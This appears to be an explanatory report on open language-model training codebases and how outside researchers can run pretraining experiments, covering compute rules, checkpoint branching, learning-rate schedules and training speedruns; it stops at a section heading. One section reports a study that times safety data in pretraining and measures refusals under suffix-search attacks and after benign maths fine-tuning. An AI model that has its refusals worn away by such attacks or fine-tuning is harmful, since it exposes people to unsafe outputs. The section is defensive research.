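# Open training codebases and what outside researchers can learn about pretraining interventions

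## What pretraining is and what outsiders need to change it

Pretraining is the first stage of making a large language model, and usually by far the largest. A neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, most of them from the web. Later, shorter stages turn the result into an assistant. For years only a few well-funded organizations could pretrain models at scale, so only they could test the effects of changing pretraining. For example, they could test whether a model that never reads about a dangerous subject stays ignorant of it, or whether text about well-behaved AI systems leads to a better-behaved model. An open training codebase is published software for a pretraining run, which anyone with enough chips can use to repeat or alter the run. Together with public datasets and documented settings, these codebases have made it possible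 for universities, nonprofits and government bodies to do some of these experiments.

### How a language model is made

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, single characters or bytes, and which on average come out somewhat shorter than an English word. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, give the standard formulation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

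p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

A model that predicts the next token can score any text. It can also write text by choosing a token, appending it and predicting the next one.

The predictions depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are millions to hundreds of billions of numbers that the network multiplies and adds to turn the preceding tokens into a probability for every possible next token. The parameters start out random. The training program feeds in a batch of text and computes the loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. It then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss and moves the parameter slightly that way, with the learning rate controlling the size of the step. The method can use so much text because the right answers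 are already in the text and nobody has to label it.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training a 32-billion-parameter model built at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. The main stage of pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens. Midtraining, the next stage, used 100 billion, and a further stage to accustom the model to long documents used another 100 billion. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. The main stage took more than 44 of them, and all of post-training took about nine.

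Midtraining is the newest of these stages, and Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes general text with more specialized data than before. *ReMiT* (2026) describes two changes that usually mark its start. The emphasis in the data shifts from quantity to quality, with more code, science and worked reasoning, and the learning rate, constant until then, falls quickly to near zero. Some papers call the stage annealing or cooldown. The model that results from pretraining and midtraining, before any later training, is called a base model.

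The common explanation for a separate stage is that it bridges the gap between general web text and the very different maths problems and code used in post-training, since an abrupt switch makes the model forget things. Liu and colleagues tested this on models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on 128 billion tokens, and in some runs specialized data replaced a share of the web text from a set point onwards. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning. When code made up 20% of the mix, the largest model's loss on Python code after fine-tuning fell from 2.174 to 1.888, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token rose from about 11% to about 15%. Maths data lowered the loss on school maths problems from 0.942 to 0.851, and the model also retained more of its ability to predict ordinary web text. Neither data from the wrong domain nor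 a general collection of instructions had much effect.

These models are small, and a lower loss does not necessarily make a better assistant. But the comparison is controlled, and the direction of the result is consistent with findings from larger systems. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that leaving maths and coding entirely to post-training in those systems risks damaging general abilities.

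Post-training makes the base model usable. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 first learned to imitate worked answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, in which it tried problems and was rewarded for successful attempts. The division between pretraining as the source of knowledge and post-training as the stage that teaches a model how to respond is rough at best. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training, so even the base model has seen a good deal of text in the style of an assistant.

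### Six operations per parameter per token

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A rule that goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the approximate total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, derives the six in an appendix. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out the corrections takes about twice as many operations, or four more, because the program has to trace the error back through the network's intermediate results as well as to its parameters. The rule ignores attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, which typically accounted for less than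 10% of the total in that paper's models. If a design uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports 117 trillion operations a second on each Nvidia A100 chip. At that rate, a single chip would finish the training in about twelve days. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take the same chip 85 years.

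The small example uses 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Developers now use far more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two, and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has about 170. Training at 20 makes sense for an outsider with a small budget, but the resulting model has been trained on far less data for its size than the systems it is supposed to represent.

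### Why finished weights are not enough

A pretraining intervention is a deliberate change to the data, objective or procedure of pretraining or midtraining, made to see its effect on the finished model. Researchers who have only a model's weights can inspect the model and train it further, but they cannot determine what it would have been like if it had been pretrained on different data, because further training starts from whatever the model has already learned. They can try to suppress what it has learned about a subject, but suppression may not have the same effect as leaving the subject out of the training data. To study the effect of leaving it out, somebody has to train a model without the relevant text and compare it with a model trained on that text.

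To test a change to pretraining, an outside researcher needs the training data in the form the original run used, so that they can change one part and keep the rest the same. They also need the code, a working recipe (the full specification of data mix, architecture, settings and schedule), and enough compute for at least two runs, unless someone has already published the unaltered one.

The recipe is easy to underrate, but even teams with full control of their runs could not afford to tune every setting or fix every mistake. Black and colleagues could not afford to search for good settings at 20 billion parameters, so they interpolated the learning rate between those of two GPT-3 models. They also accidentally gave the network two separate normalization steps instead of a shared one, and noticed too late to restart the run. Small experiments afterwards suggested that the mistake did no harm.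 At OpenAI, Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left test questions in GPT-3's training data, but they kept the model as it was because retraining would have cost too much. A newcomer without these teams' experience or hardware has good reason to start from a recipe that others have already debugged.

### Open-weight and fully open models

Many models loosely called "open" come with almost none of this. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Ai2 model, describes such weights as only the final artifact of a long development process. It uses "fully open" only for releases that also include the training data, the training code and a documented recipe. Olmo, Marin and Apertus are current examples of fully open models. The table compares a typical open-weight release with Olmo 3, which includes more than that definition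 requires.

| | Typical open-weight release | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes |
| Base model | Often, but not for Qwen 3 32B | Yes |
| Checkpoints (weights saved during training) | No | Yes, from every stage |
| Training data | No | The exact mixes, the larger pools behind them, and small samples for cheap experiments |
| Data-processing code | No | Yes |
| Training code and settings | No | Yes |
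| Training logs | No | Yes |

Lack of access to training data can undermine research even when nobody intends to retrain a model. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards improved an open-weight model as much as learning with correct ones. A likely reason is that the midtraining data already contained the test questions, but outsiders could not check this directly because the data was unpublished.

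People disagree about whether an open model's training data may include material produced by models that are not fully open. The computer scientist Ben Recht, in the blog post *Open and Shut*, calls Olmo a laudable example of an open model but lists where, on his reading of its report, other companies' models helped produce the data. Meta's Llama annotated a maths dataset, Alibaba's Qwen generated some of the maths text for the later stages, and OpenAI's GPT-4 produced some reasoning traces. Llama and Qwen have public weights but no public training data, and GPT-4 has neither. Recht says he is no purist and would accept the annotated dataset, but he does not settle the harder cases or the question of what closed models' terms of service permit. A reader's comment under the post argues that an open corpus should exclude the output of closed models altogether.

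The strict line seems stricter than an experimenter needs. Anyone can download the generated text and repeat the run, which satisfies Recht's own test that any team with the corpus, the software and the computing resources could build the model from scratch. But outsiders can't alter the model that wrote the text. If a researcher removes every human-written document on some subject, the synthetic text can bring the subject back in, because the model that generated it may well have been trained on those documents. Studies of how models acquire their behavior have a similar problem, since generated answers reflect the behavior of the model that produced them. Full openness at least lets the researcher search the synthetic text for such leaks.

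### From GPT-3 to Pythia

OpenAI described GPT-3 in some detail in 2020 but did not release what outsiders would need to reproduce it. Brown and colleagues gave layer counts, learning rates, batch sizes and the shares of the data mix: 60% filtered web crawl, 22% pages collected by following links, 8% each from two collections called Books1 and Books2, and 3% Wikipedia. They disclosed little about the two book collections except that they were "internet-based". Outsiders could query the model through a commercial interface. Two years later, Black and colleagues still had to rely on an estimate of the size of the models behind that interface. When they compared their own model with GPT-3, they called the training data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor".

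Their group was EleutherAI, which Le Scao and colleagues describe as the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China until their own project, BigScience, began. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, in 2021. It followed in 2022 with GPT-NeoX-20B, releasing the weights, the training code and a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps. The group gave AI safety research as one of its reasons for the release. The training data was the Pile, a public collection of 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. Also in 2022, BigScience, with hundreds of people contributing to the released work, used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size covering 46 human languages, and published the weights and code. These projects showed that outsiders could build large models, but they were less useful for explaining them. For example, the GPT-Neo models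 had trained on slightly different datasets in different orders, so a difference between two of them could have several causes. EleutherAI designed its next release, Pythia, to address that problem.

For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicates. For each version of the dataset, they trained every size on the same text in the same order for about 300 billion tokens. They published 154 checkpoints per model and a tool that reconstructs the contents of every batch, so researchers can determine exactly what text a model had been trained on by any point in training.

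This made it possible to run interventions with little compute. The team resumed training from a checkpoint and its saved optimizer state, with 7% of the run left, using the same remaining data but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The original run served as the baseline, which required no extra training. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the repeated portion takes about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the rule above, against 1.2 × 10²² for a full run. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations with their stereotypical gender, stereotyped answers became less frequent at all four sizes tested, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model shifted to an anti-stereotypical bias. General language ability declined only slightly. Results on a second bias test moved in the same direction but were noisy, and Biderman and colleagues leave open whether that test is reliable. Neither test was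 designed for this type of model, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Biderman and colleagues call this procedure (altering part of the data, retraining, and comparing with the baseline) an "intervention".

Two further studies in the paper analyzed the existing training record without changing the training. One tested whether a model is more likely to memorize text that appears late in training. The team counted a passage as memorized if its first 32 tokens led the model to reproduce the next 32 exactly, and found such passages spread evenly over the run. A developer therefore cannot prevent memorization by moving sensitive text to the beginning or the end. In the other study, the team found that the accuracy of models with at least 2.8 billion parameters on a question began to correlate with how often the relevant terms had appeared in the data after about 45%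 of training, but not before. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern, so an outsider who had tested only a 1-billion-parameter model would have missed it.

Pythia's weakness is its age. When Ai2 announced Olmicro, a new suite of small models, in November 2026, it said Pythia had been very useful to researchers but language models had changed substantially since 2023. For example, Pythia trained on one corpus from start to finish, so its checkpoints include no midtraining stage where researchers could intervene.

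## Choosing the training stage at which to intervene

Biderman and colleagues tested whether changing the pronouns in Pythia's training data late in a run would shift the model's bias. This took relatively little compute because they could resume from a saved checkpoint. To learn how a model turns out when it never reads the original pronouns, they would have had to train from random weights. An experiment takes more compute the earlier in training it intervenes.

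### Four places to start

Fine-tuning a finished model requires by far the least compute. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used about 16 GPU-hours to fine-tune a 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 5,000 to pretrain it. Fine-tuning can show what a finished model can learn and how much further training it takes to remove a behavior, but not whether the behavior came from pretraining, midtraining or post-training, because the model has already been through all three.

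A researcher can also continue pretraining a base model on perhaps billions of tokens of documents before post-training. This tests whether extra text on a subject changes the resulting assistant, but it is a poor substitute for including that text throughout pretraining. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches for code, using 160-million-parameter models trained on 128 billion tokens. One run included 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards. Another trained only on web text until 83 billion tokens, then only on code. The late-switching run trained on about twice as much code, yet its loss after fine-tuning on Python was higher (2.219 against 2.134). It also predicted web text worse than a model with no code stage. The runs differed in both when code was introduced and its share of the data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

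Branching means loading a checkpoint from partway through a run and finishing the run on altered data. It suits questions about the effect of late data, such as whether filtering only the last part of the run is enough, but it cannot undo the training that came before the checkpoint. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of data filtering, and the work of Tice and colleagues on text about AI both include experimental arms that change only a late stage.

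Training from scratch is necessary when the model must never have read certain text, and it is the natural choice for changes that have to apply from the first step, such as a different tokenizer. But an outside researcher who pays for whole runs will usually have to use a smaller model, and then can't be sure that a larger one would respond the same way.

### Why the learning rate matters for branching

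Much of the difficulty in starting from someone else's checkpoint comes from the learning rate. Under the common cosine schedule, the rate falls after a short warmup along half a cosine wave, from its peak to a minimum at a final step T that the developer fixes in advance:

rate at step t = minimum + ½ × (peak − minimum) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

Since T appears in the formula, every checkpoint depends on the planned length of the run. By the end of the run, the learning rate has reached its minimum, and further training at that rate changes the weights very little. To teach the base model much, a researcher has to raise the rate again, which is called re-warming, but this itself harms the model. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023), performance fell after re-warming even when the data stayed the same, and it did not recover. With a higher peak rate, the model learned new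 data better but lost more performance on the old data. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) reports that every warmup tried on a model already trained on 8 trillion tokens lowered accuracy, and that it was best to keep lowering the learning rate from its final value.

If researchers re-warm a model (raise its learning rate again) to train it on new text and then compare it with the original, the difference reflects both the re-warming and the new text. A fairer baseline is a copy of the original re-warmed in the same way on ordinary text.

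The warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids most of this trouble. The learning rate rises, stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. The constant rate doesn't depend on the run's length, so a researcher can take any checkpoint from that phase, continue training at the same rate and start the decay when the budget requires it. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) describes the constant-rate run as a main branch, with decaying side branches that each produce a finished model. It also finds that a cosine-trained model with a similar loss does worse when training continues later.

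Developers seem to lose little performance by using this schedule. *CoPeP* (2026), a study of protein models, reports a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 5.43 with this schedule and 5.44 with a cosine schedule. Before training on each new dataset, the CoPeP team discarded the decayed steps and returned to the last checkpoint at the full learning rate.

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives settings that an outsider could copy. Each branch starts at the constant-phase checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text. It has no new warmup, keeps all other settings, and decays for about 20% as many steps as the constant phase lasted. The rate during the decay is

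peak × (1 − √(fraction of the decay completed))

so it is down to 29% of the peak by the halfway point.

Every arm of the experiment needs learning-rate decay, because a model still training at a constant rate looks worse than it will once finished. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) reports that three search and recommendation scores rose by 3% to 8% after one model's learning rate was decayed, although the decay also added 20,000 training steps. Developers often change other things when the decay begins. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil model, notes that the loss dropped at that point, but the data mix and context length also changed, so the curve doesn't show how much each contributed. An experimenter has to keep everything except the intervention the same across arms.

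### What to restore besides the weights

Resuming a run properly requires the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients (which give the direction of each correction) and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each step. Without these averages, the first steps after a restart are badly scaled. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) tested a method for reconstructing lost optimizer state in small GPT-2 runs, and in one setting the method recovered only 21% of the lost performance. The paper recommends saving the full state whenever possible.

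Checkpoints that include optimizer state are large. A research proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek funding, estimates about 3.5 gigabytes for the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and six times that for a checkpoint with optimizer state. A project that publishes hundreds of checkpoints may leave the optimizer state out to save space, so researchers may want to check whether it is included before planning a branch.

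A branch also needs the step number, which determines the learning rate, and the position in the data. If the data loader restarts at the first document, the branch rereads old text and misses text that the original run went on to use, so the original is no longer a clean baseline.

### What a branch saves

Suppose a run uses 550 billion tokens and the intervention concerns only the last tenth. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training a branch from the checkpoint at 495 billion tokens takes 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, against 2.3 × 10²² for the whole run. This tenfold reduction requires that both the checkpoint and the finished baseline are already published. Without the checkpoint, the researcher must also train on the first 495 billion tokens, and the reduction then depends on how many experimental arms share that training.

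| Experiment | Tokens with branching (billions) | Tokens with every new arm from scratch (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| One altered arm; checkpoint and baseline already public | 55 | 550 |
| One altered arm and a baseline; nothing public | 605 | 1,100 |
| Four altered arms and a baseline; nothing public | 770 | 2,750 |

Filtering only the last tenth of the run takes less compute, but it is a weaker intervention. If one token in a thousand concerns a dangerous subject, the full run contains 550 million such tokens, and filtering the last tenth removes only 55 million of them, after the model has trained on the other 495 million. Branching earlier removes more of these tokens but saves less compute. The Manifund proposal would branch at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of a 100-billion-token run, and its 40 continued runs would need 2 trillion tokens, half of what 40 full runs would need.

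### When safety data should begin

Sam and colleagues directly tested the timing of safety data, using three changes to the data from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The first used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages so that they kept the useful facts but explained the danger. The second turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request. The third inserted a special tag at random points in harmful text, so that the model being trained learned to predict the tag where content was unsafe. The tag makes possible a decoding method called SafeBeam, which generates ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

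Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The team introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. Before that point, the model trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe. The team then measured how often harmful requests succeeded against the base model, after instruction tuning, and again after fine-tuning on school maths problems. Fine-tuning on maths problems can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though the problems themselves are harmless.

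With ordinary sampling, the safest base models and instruction-tuned models came from starting at 20% or 60%. Timing mattered most after the maths fine-tuning, where starting at 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% gave the best results in all three tests. Against attacks that search for a string of characters to break down a model's refusals, starting at 20% or 60% helped under SafeBeam, but timing made no noticeable difference under ordinary sampling. General ability did not suffer meaningfully. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly under SafeBeam when the safety data came early, but not under ordinary sampling.

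The paper's abstract concludes that earlier is generally better, which seems too strong. Under ordinary sampling, the safest start was never the very beginning.

Another reason for caution is that models that start the safety mix later also train on it for fewer tokens: 600 billion for a start at 0%, 480 billion at 20%, and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model. That is a good argument against quantity as the whole explanation, but separating the effects of quantity and timing would take runs that place a fixed amount of safety data at different points in training. The error bars on the attack tests come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't measure how much two pretraining runs with the same starting point would differ. Finally, none of the models began training on ordinary,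 unfiltered web text, so the experiment provides little evidence about adding safety data to somebody else's half-trained model, which is what an outsider who branches from a public checkpoint would usually be doing.

### Early and late data in other experiments

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed amount of text about music between pretraining and a later stage devoted to it, then fine-tuned the models on chemistry. They mainly used models with 135 million parameters. Moving more of the music text into pretraining made the models worse at predicting such text just after the music stage, but better at it after the chemistry stage. In other runs, each model trained on the music text until it stopped improving. Those models performed almost the same until they were fine-tuned on chemistry. A researcher who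 evaluates models immediately after the intervention could easily choose the wrong training schedule.

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) also supports early exposure. Abstract training data improved later question answering most when it came before ordinary language, less when it came in the middle, and not at all on average when it came afterwards.

Memorization seems to work the other way round. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting book passages, biographies and test questions during a particular half or quarter of training. The final model did not memorize text inserted only in the first quarter, and it memorized the most when all the insertions came in the last quarter. This is hard to reconcile with the even spread of memorized passages in Pythia. Hubble is better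 evidence about cause, because its team randomly chose which texts to insert and how often, while the Pythia team could only observe what was already in the Pile. Putting sensitive text early in training therefore probably does offer some protection. Inserting text in a branch over the last tenth of a run is also likely to exaggerate how well a model would remember the same text from a typical point in training.

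The learning rate complicates most comparisons of early and late data. Liu and colleagues varied the start of code midtraining between 12 billion and 105 billion tokens, and the share of code between 10% and 80%. An 80% share gave the best results when it started early, but at 105 billion tokens it did much worse than a 10% share. They suggest the model had by then lost some of its ability to adapt. But they used a cosine schedule, which completes about 92% of its decay by 105 billion of 128 billion tokens, so the learning rate was also very low when the late code was introduced.

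*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows, across more than 250 runs, that the best time to add new data can depend on the learning rate schedule. The main model had 630 million parameters, and each comparison kept the amount of maths text fixed. When the rate decayed throughout the final stage, mixing the maths in earlier gave the lower loss on maths. When the rate stayed constant, adding it all at the end was better. The best results in all 19 sweeps came from introducing the new data at the full learning rate and decaying the rate only over the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained it. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that extra curated data in the final 10% of training helped under warmup-stable-decay and slightly hurt under cosine. Sam and colleagues used a single schedule, so their ranking of starting points might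 not hold under a different one.

Spreading the data evenly is a strong baseline. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that, under three learning-rate schedules, only the best position for a block of code data beat an even mix. Timing may also matter less in larger models. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that, on simple language tasks, models with plenty of spare capacity recovered from unhelpful early training with little or no early exposure to the later data.

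### A procedure for choosing

1. If the question is what a model would be like without certain text, or with a change in place from the first step, train from scratch and reduce the model size until the budget covers a baseline as well.
2. If the question concerns only the later part of training, look for a public checkpoint from a constant-rate phase, with its optimizer state and data order, and branch from it. Run an unaltered branch too, unless resuming the original run reproduces its published results.
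3. If no such checkpoint exists and the question is about adding text, continue pretraining from a base model. Give a second copy the same learning-rate schedule and the same number of tokens of ordinary text.
4. If the question is what a finished model can still learn or lose, fine-tune it.
5. In any pretraining experiment, put every arm through the same post-training and then some harmless fine-tuning, and measure the effect before and after each.

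## Small codebases, speedruns and what a cheap model can show

Almost anyone can afford to train a model from random weights if a very weak one will do. Most of the code for such runs descends from nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's small program for pretraining models like OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). In 2024 Karpathy released llm.c, which trains the same kind of model in C and has a second version in Python. Jordan (2024) used the Python version as the starting point for *Modded-NanoGPT*, a public competition to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible.

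NanoGPT covers only pretraining, while *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) covers everything from building the tokenizer to chatting with the finished model in a browser. Willison's blog post on the launch, also titled *nanochat*, put the code at about 8,000 lines. Four hours of training on a rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips cost about $100 and produced a model that could hold a conversation. Training for 12 hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2.

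Nanochat is usually a better choice than modded-nanogpt for studying a pretraining intervention. It includes post-training, so a researcher can check whether an effect persists afterward, and Karpathy keeps the code short and readable. Modded-nanogpt trains only a base model, and its contributors have tuned the code to one model on one type of machine.

### Starting a run

| Step | File in nanochat | What it does |
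|---|---|---|
| Prepare the text | `dev/repackage_data_reference.py` | Packs documents into numbered files called shards |
| Download the text | `nanochat/dataset.py` | Fetches ready-made shards |
| Build the tokenizer | `scripts/tok_train.py` | Learns a vocabulary from the text |
| Feed the model | `nanochat/dataloader.py` | Tokenizes the text and divides it among the chips |
| Define the model | `nanochat/gpt.py`, `nanochat/optim.py` | Contain the network and the optimizers |
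| Pretrain | `scripts/base_train.py` | Runs the training loop |
| Test the base model | `scripts/base_eval.py` | Measures prediction error and question answering |
| Post-train | `scripts/chat_sft.py`, `scripts/chat_rl.py` | Fine-tune on conversations, then apply reinforcement learning |
| Use the result | `scripts/chat_eval.py`, `scripts/chat_web.py` | Test the chat model and open a chat page |

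On a machine with eight H100s, `bash runs/speedrun.sh` downloads ready-made shards, trains the tokenizer and the model, and fine-tunes the model on conversations. It leaves out reinforcement learning. Once it has finished, `python -m scripts.chat_web` opens the chat page. For pretraining alone, three commands are enough once the software is installed:

```
python -m nanochat.dataset -n 150
python -m scripts.tok_train
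torchrun --standalone --nproc_per_node=8 -m scripts.base_train -- --depth=12
```

The last command trains a 12-layer model in about five minutes. The `--depth` option sets the number of layers, and the program calculates the width, learning rates and length of training from it. Without `torchrun`, the same code runs on a single chip with nearly identical results but takes eight times as long.

A data filter belongs in the first step, where it can drop documents before they go into shards. The tokenizer needs some care, because training a new one on the filtered text would change how the model reads everything else. It is simplest to train one tokenizer and use it in every arm. If the tokenizers do differ, nanochat's measure of prediction error still allows a comparison, since it divides by the length of the text in bytes:

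bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Modded-nanogpt has fewer files than nanochat. `data/cached_fineweb10B.py` downloads tokenized text from FineWeb, a public web dataset, and `run.sh` starts the training. *NanoGPT Speedrun*, an AI-generated overview by lzwjava, lists `train_gpt.py` as containing the model, optimizers and training loop, and `triton_kernels.py` as containing custom GPU code. Because the text is already tokenized, filtering by document takes more work than in nanochat.

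### How a speedrun works

In a speedrun, contestants compete to reach a fixed target in the least time on fixed hardware. In modded-nanogpt, the hardware is eight H100s and the target is a loss of 3.28 on held-out FineWeb text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3.8% for the correct next token. Jordan took the target from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants may change the architecture, optimizer and batch size, but not the stream of training or test tokens. Since identical runs end at slightly different losses, contestants must submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average meets the target.

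A class project at Yale shows how much work can go into a small gain. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a couple of dozen attempted changes, most of which made the model worse. The record program took 1,440 scheduled steps and reached an average loss of 3.2794 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0015. Cutting 30 steps raised the loss to 3.2832, which was too high to pass. The change that worked was to attention. Attention's output for a token partly repeats information the network already holds about that token, so the students subtracted some of the repetition and let each attention head learn how much to remove. With this change, the program passed with 30 fewer steps, averaging a loss of 3.2787 and saving about half a second.

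Nanochat's target is the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.6 billion parameters. A model, again trained on eight H100s, has to beat GPT-2's CORE score of 0.2565, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Contestants may change the training data, which is forbidden in modded-nanogpt. Only the training steps are timed.

CORE scores are noisy. When Karpathy ran one record configuration seven times, the scores in nanochat's *Leaderboard* ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three of the seven were below GPT-2's. The average, 0.2571, beat GPT-2's score by about a third of the average's standard error, which would not have qualified as a record under modded-nanogpt's rules. The next entry was more convincing, with an average of 0.2690 over five runs.

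### Where the speed came from

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records in modded-nanogpt between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. Some of the larger early steps, and two smaller ones that concern number formats and batch size, appear in Jordan's list:

| Date | Minutes before | Minutes after | Main change |
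|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 31.4 | 24.9 | The Muon optimizer |
| October 2024 | 22.3 | 15.2 | Newer activation function, normalization and initialization |
| November 2024 | 7.2 | 5.03 | FlexAttention on long sequences |
| January 2025 | 3.40 | 3.14 | 8-bit arithmetic in the last layer, and two smaller changes |
| January 2025 | 2.99 | 2.93 | Smaller batches |

Muon changes how the program corrects the network's weight matrices. The proposed correction for a matrix is itself a matrix, which linear algebra can split into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon keeps the directions and makes their strengths roughly equal, so a few strong directions no longer dominate the step. Computing the split exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and then applies the same polynomial five times, which changes each singular value s as follows:

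s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

Over five steps, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. One that starts at 1.0 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference between them almost disappears. According to Jordan, Muon was about 1.5 times as sample-efficient as Adam and added less than 2% to the running time.

The attention gains came from avoiding unnecessary comparisons between tokens. FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool, let contestants specify which earlier tokens each token could attend to and skip the rest, which made sequences of 64,000 tokens practical. By autumn 2025, according to *how the nanogpt speedrun wr dropped by 20 in 3 months*, most layers attended to only the previous 128 tokens at the start of training. Two layers started with 384, and the windows widened during training.

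Numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16 are faster to multiply but less precise. In nanochat, Karpathy switched almost all the large matrix multiplications to 8 bits. The model then learned slightly less per step, but each step finished sooner. The record training time fell from 3.04 hours to 2.91, though he also changed the model's depth and the length of training. Doubling the batch to about a million tokens cut it to 2.76 hours.

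The largest single gain on nanochat's leaderboard came from changing the training data. In March 2026 Karpathy replaced an educational selection from FineWeb with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, and the training time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. He had already tried three other datasets, including the one used for Olmo, and each made the results worse.

Many of the improvements required little originality. METR sorted the records with the help of an AI system and found that tuning, library upgrades and moderate adaptations accounted for a factor of about 21 out of the 31. The sorting is subjective, but it seems plausible given the individual records. For instance, one record cut the time by 30%, largely by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool.

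### From $43,000 to about $40

The 2019 training of GPT-2 used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip per hour:

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

In January 2026, as Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy, nanochat beat GPT-2's CORE score in 3.04 hours on one eight-chip machine. At $24 an hour for the machine:

3.04 × $24 ≈ $73

The price had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 per year. Chip-hours fell by a factor of 221, from 5,376 to about 24, through a combination of faster chips and better training methods. The hourly price of a chip fell by a factor of 2.7, from $8 to $3.

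The record time kept falling after January. Nanochat's own leaderboard file lists a run of 1.80 hours on 9 March 2026, which costs $43. RepoPilot and Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* both list a sixth run at 1.65 hours, which costs about $40. RepoPilot dates it to 14 March. These prices cover one successful run and exclude setup, evaluation and the failed experiments behind the recipe.

A modded-nanogpt run costs far less because the model is smaller. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) reported that the company's automated research system had cut the run time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. At the same hourly price, a 77.5-second run costs 52 cents, compared with $18 for the original 45-minute run. Compiling the program adds some minutes that the contest does not count.

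### Fewer operations or faster ones

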